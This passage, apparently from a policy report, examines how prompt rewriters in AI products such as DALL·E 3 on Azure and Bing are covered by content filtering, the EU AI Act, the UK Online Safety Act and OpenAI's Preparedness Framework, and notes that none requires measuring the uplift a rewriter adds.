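The clearest product documentation is for DALL·E 3 on Azure, where content filtering ran after the rewriter. The sample response in Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* includes the revised prompt and two sets of filter results, so a developer who also saved the original prompt could keep a nearly complete record. The page doesn't describe any comparison of the original and revised prompts.

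OpenAI and Anthropic also document controls at several points, but outsiders can't tell how much a rewriter raises or lowers the risk.

The European Union's AI Act covers rewriters only in part, because it has separate rules for models and for systems. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. Companies must test high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, as complete systems. An ordinary chatbot or image generator with a built-in rewriter usually isn't classed as high-risk, so neither rule clearly requires testing the rewriter and the model together. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer, because providers that follow it evaluate their models with tools and surrounding software like those in the expected use.

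The UK's Online Safety Act is more specific about search. It requires search services to assess the risks from their features, which it defines to include suggestions related to a user's search. This definition covers visible suggestions like Bing's more clearly than hidden query expansion.

Companies also set rules for themselves. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new models, agent systems and significant new features, but only for a few severe risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Neither the framework nor these laws specifically require a company to run the same harmful requests with the rewriting component on and off, so a company could follow all of them without measuring uplift.
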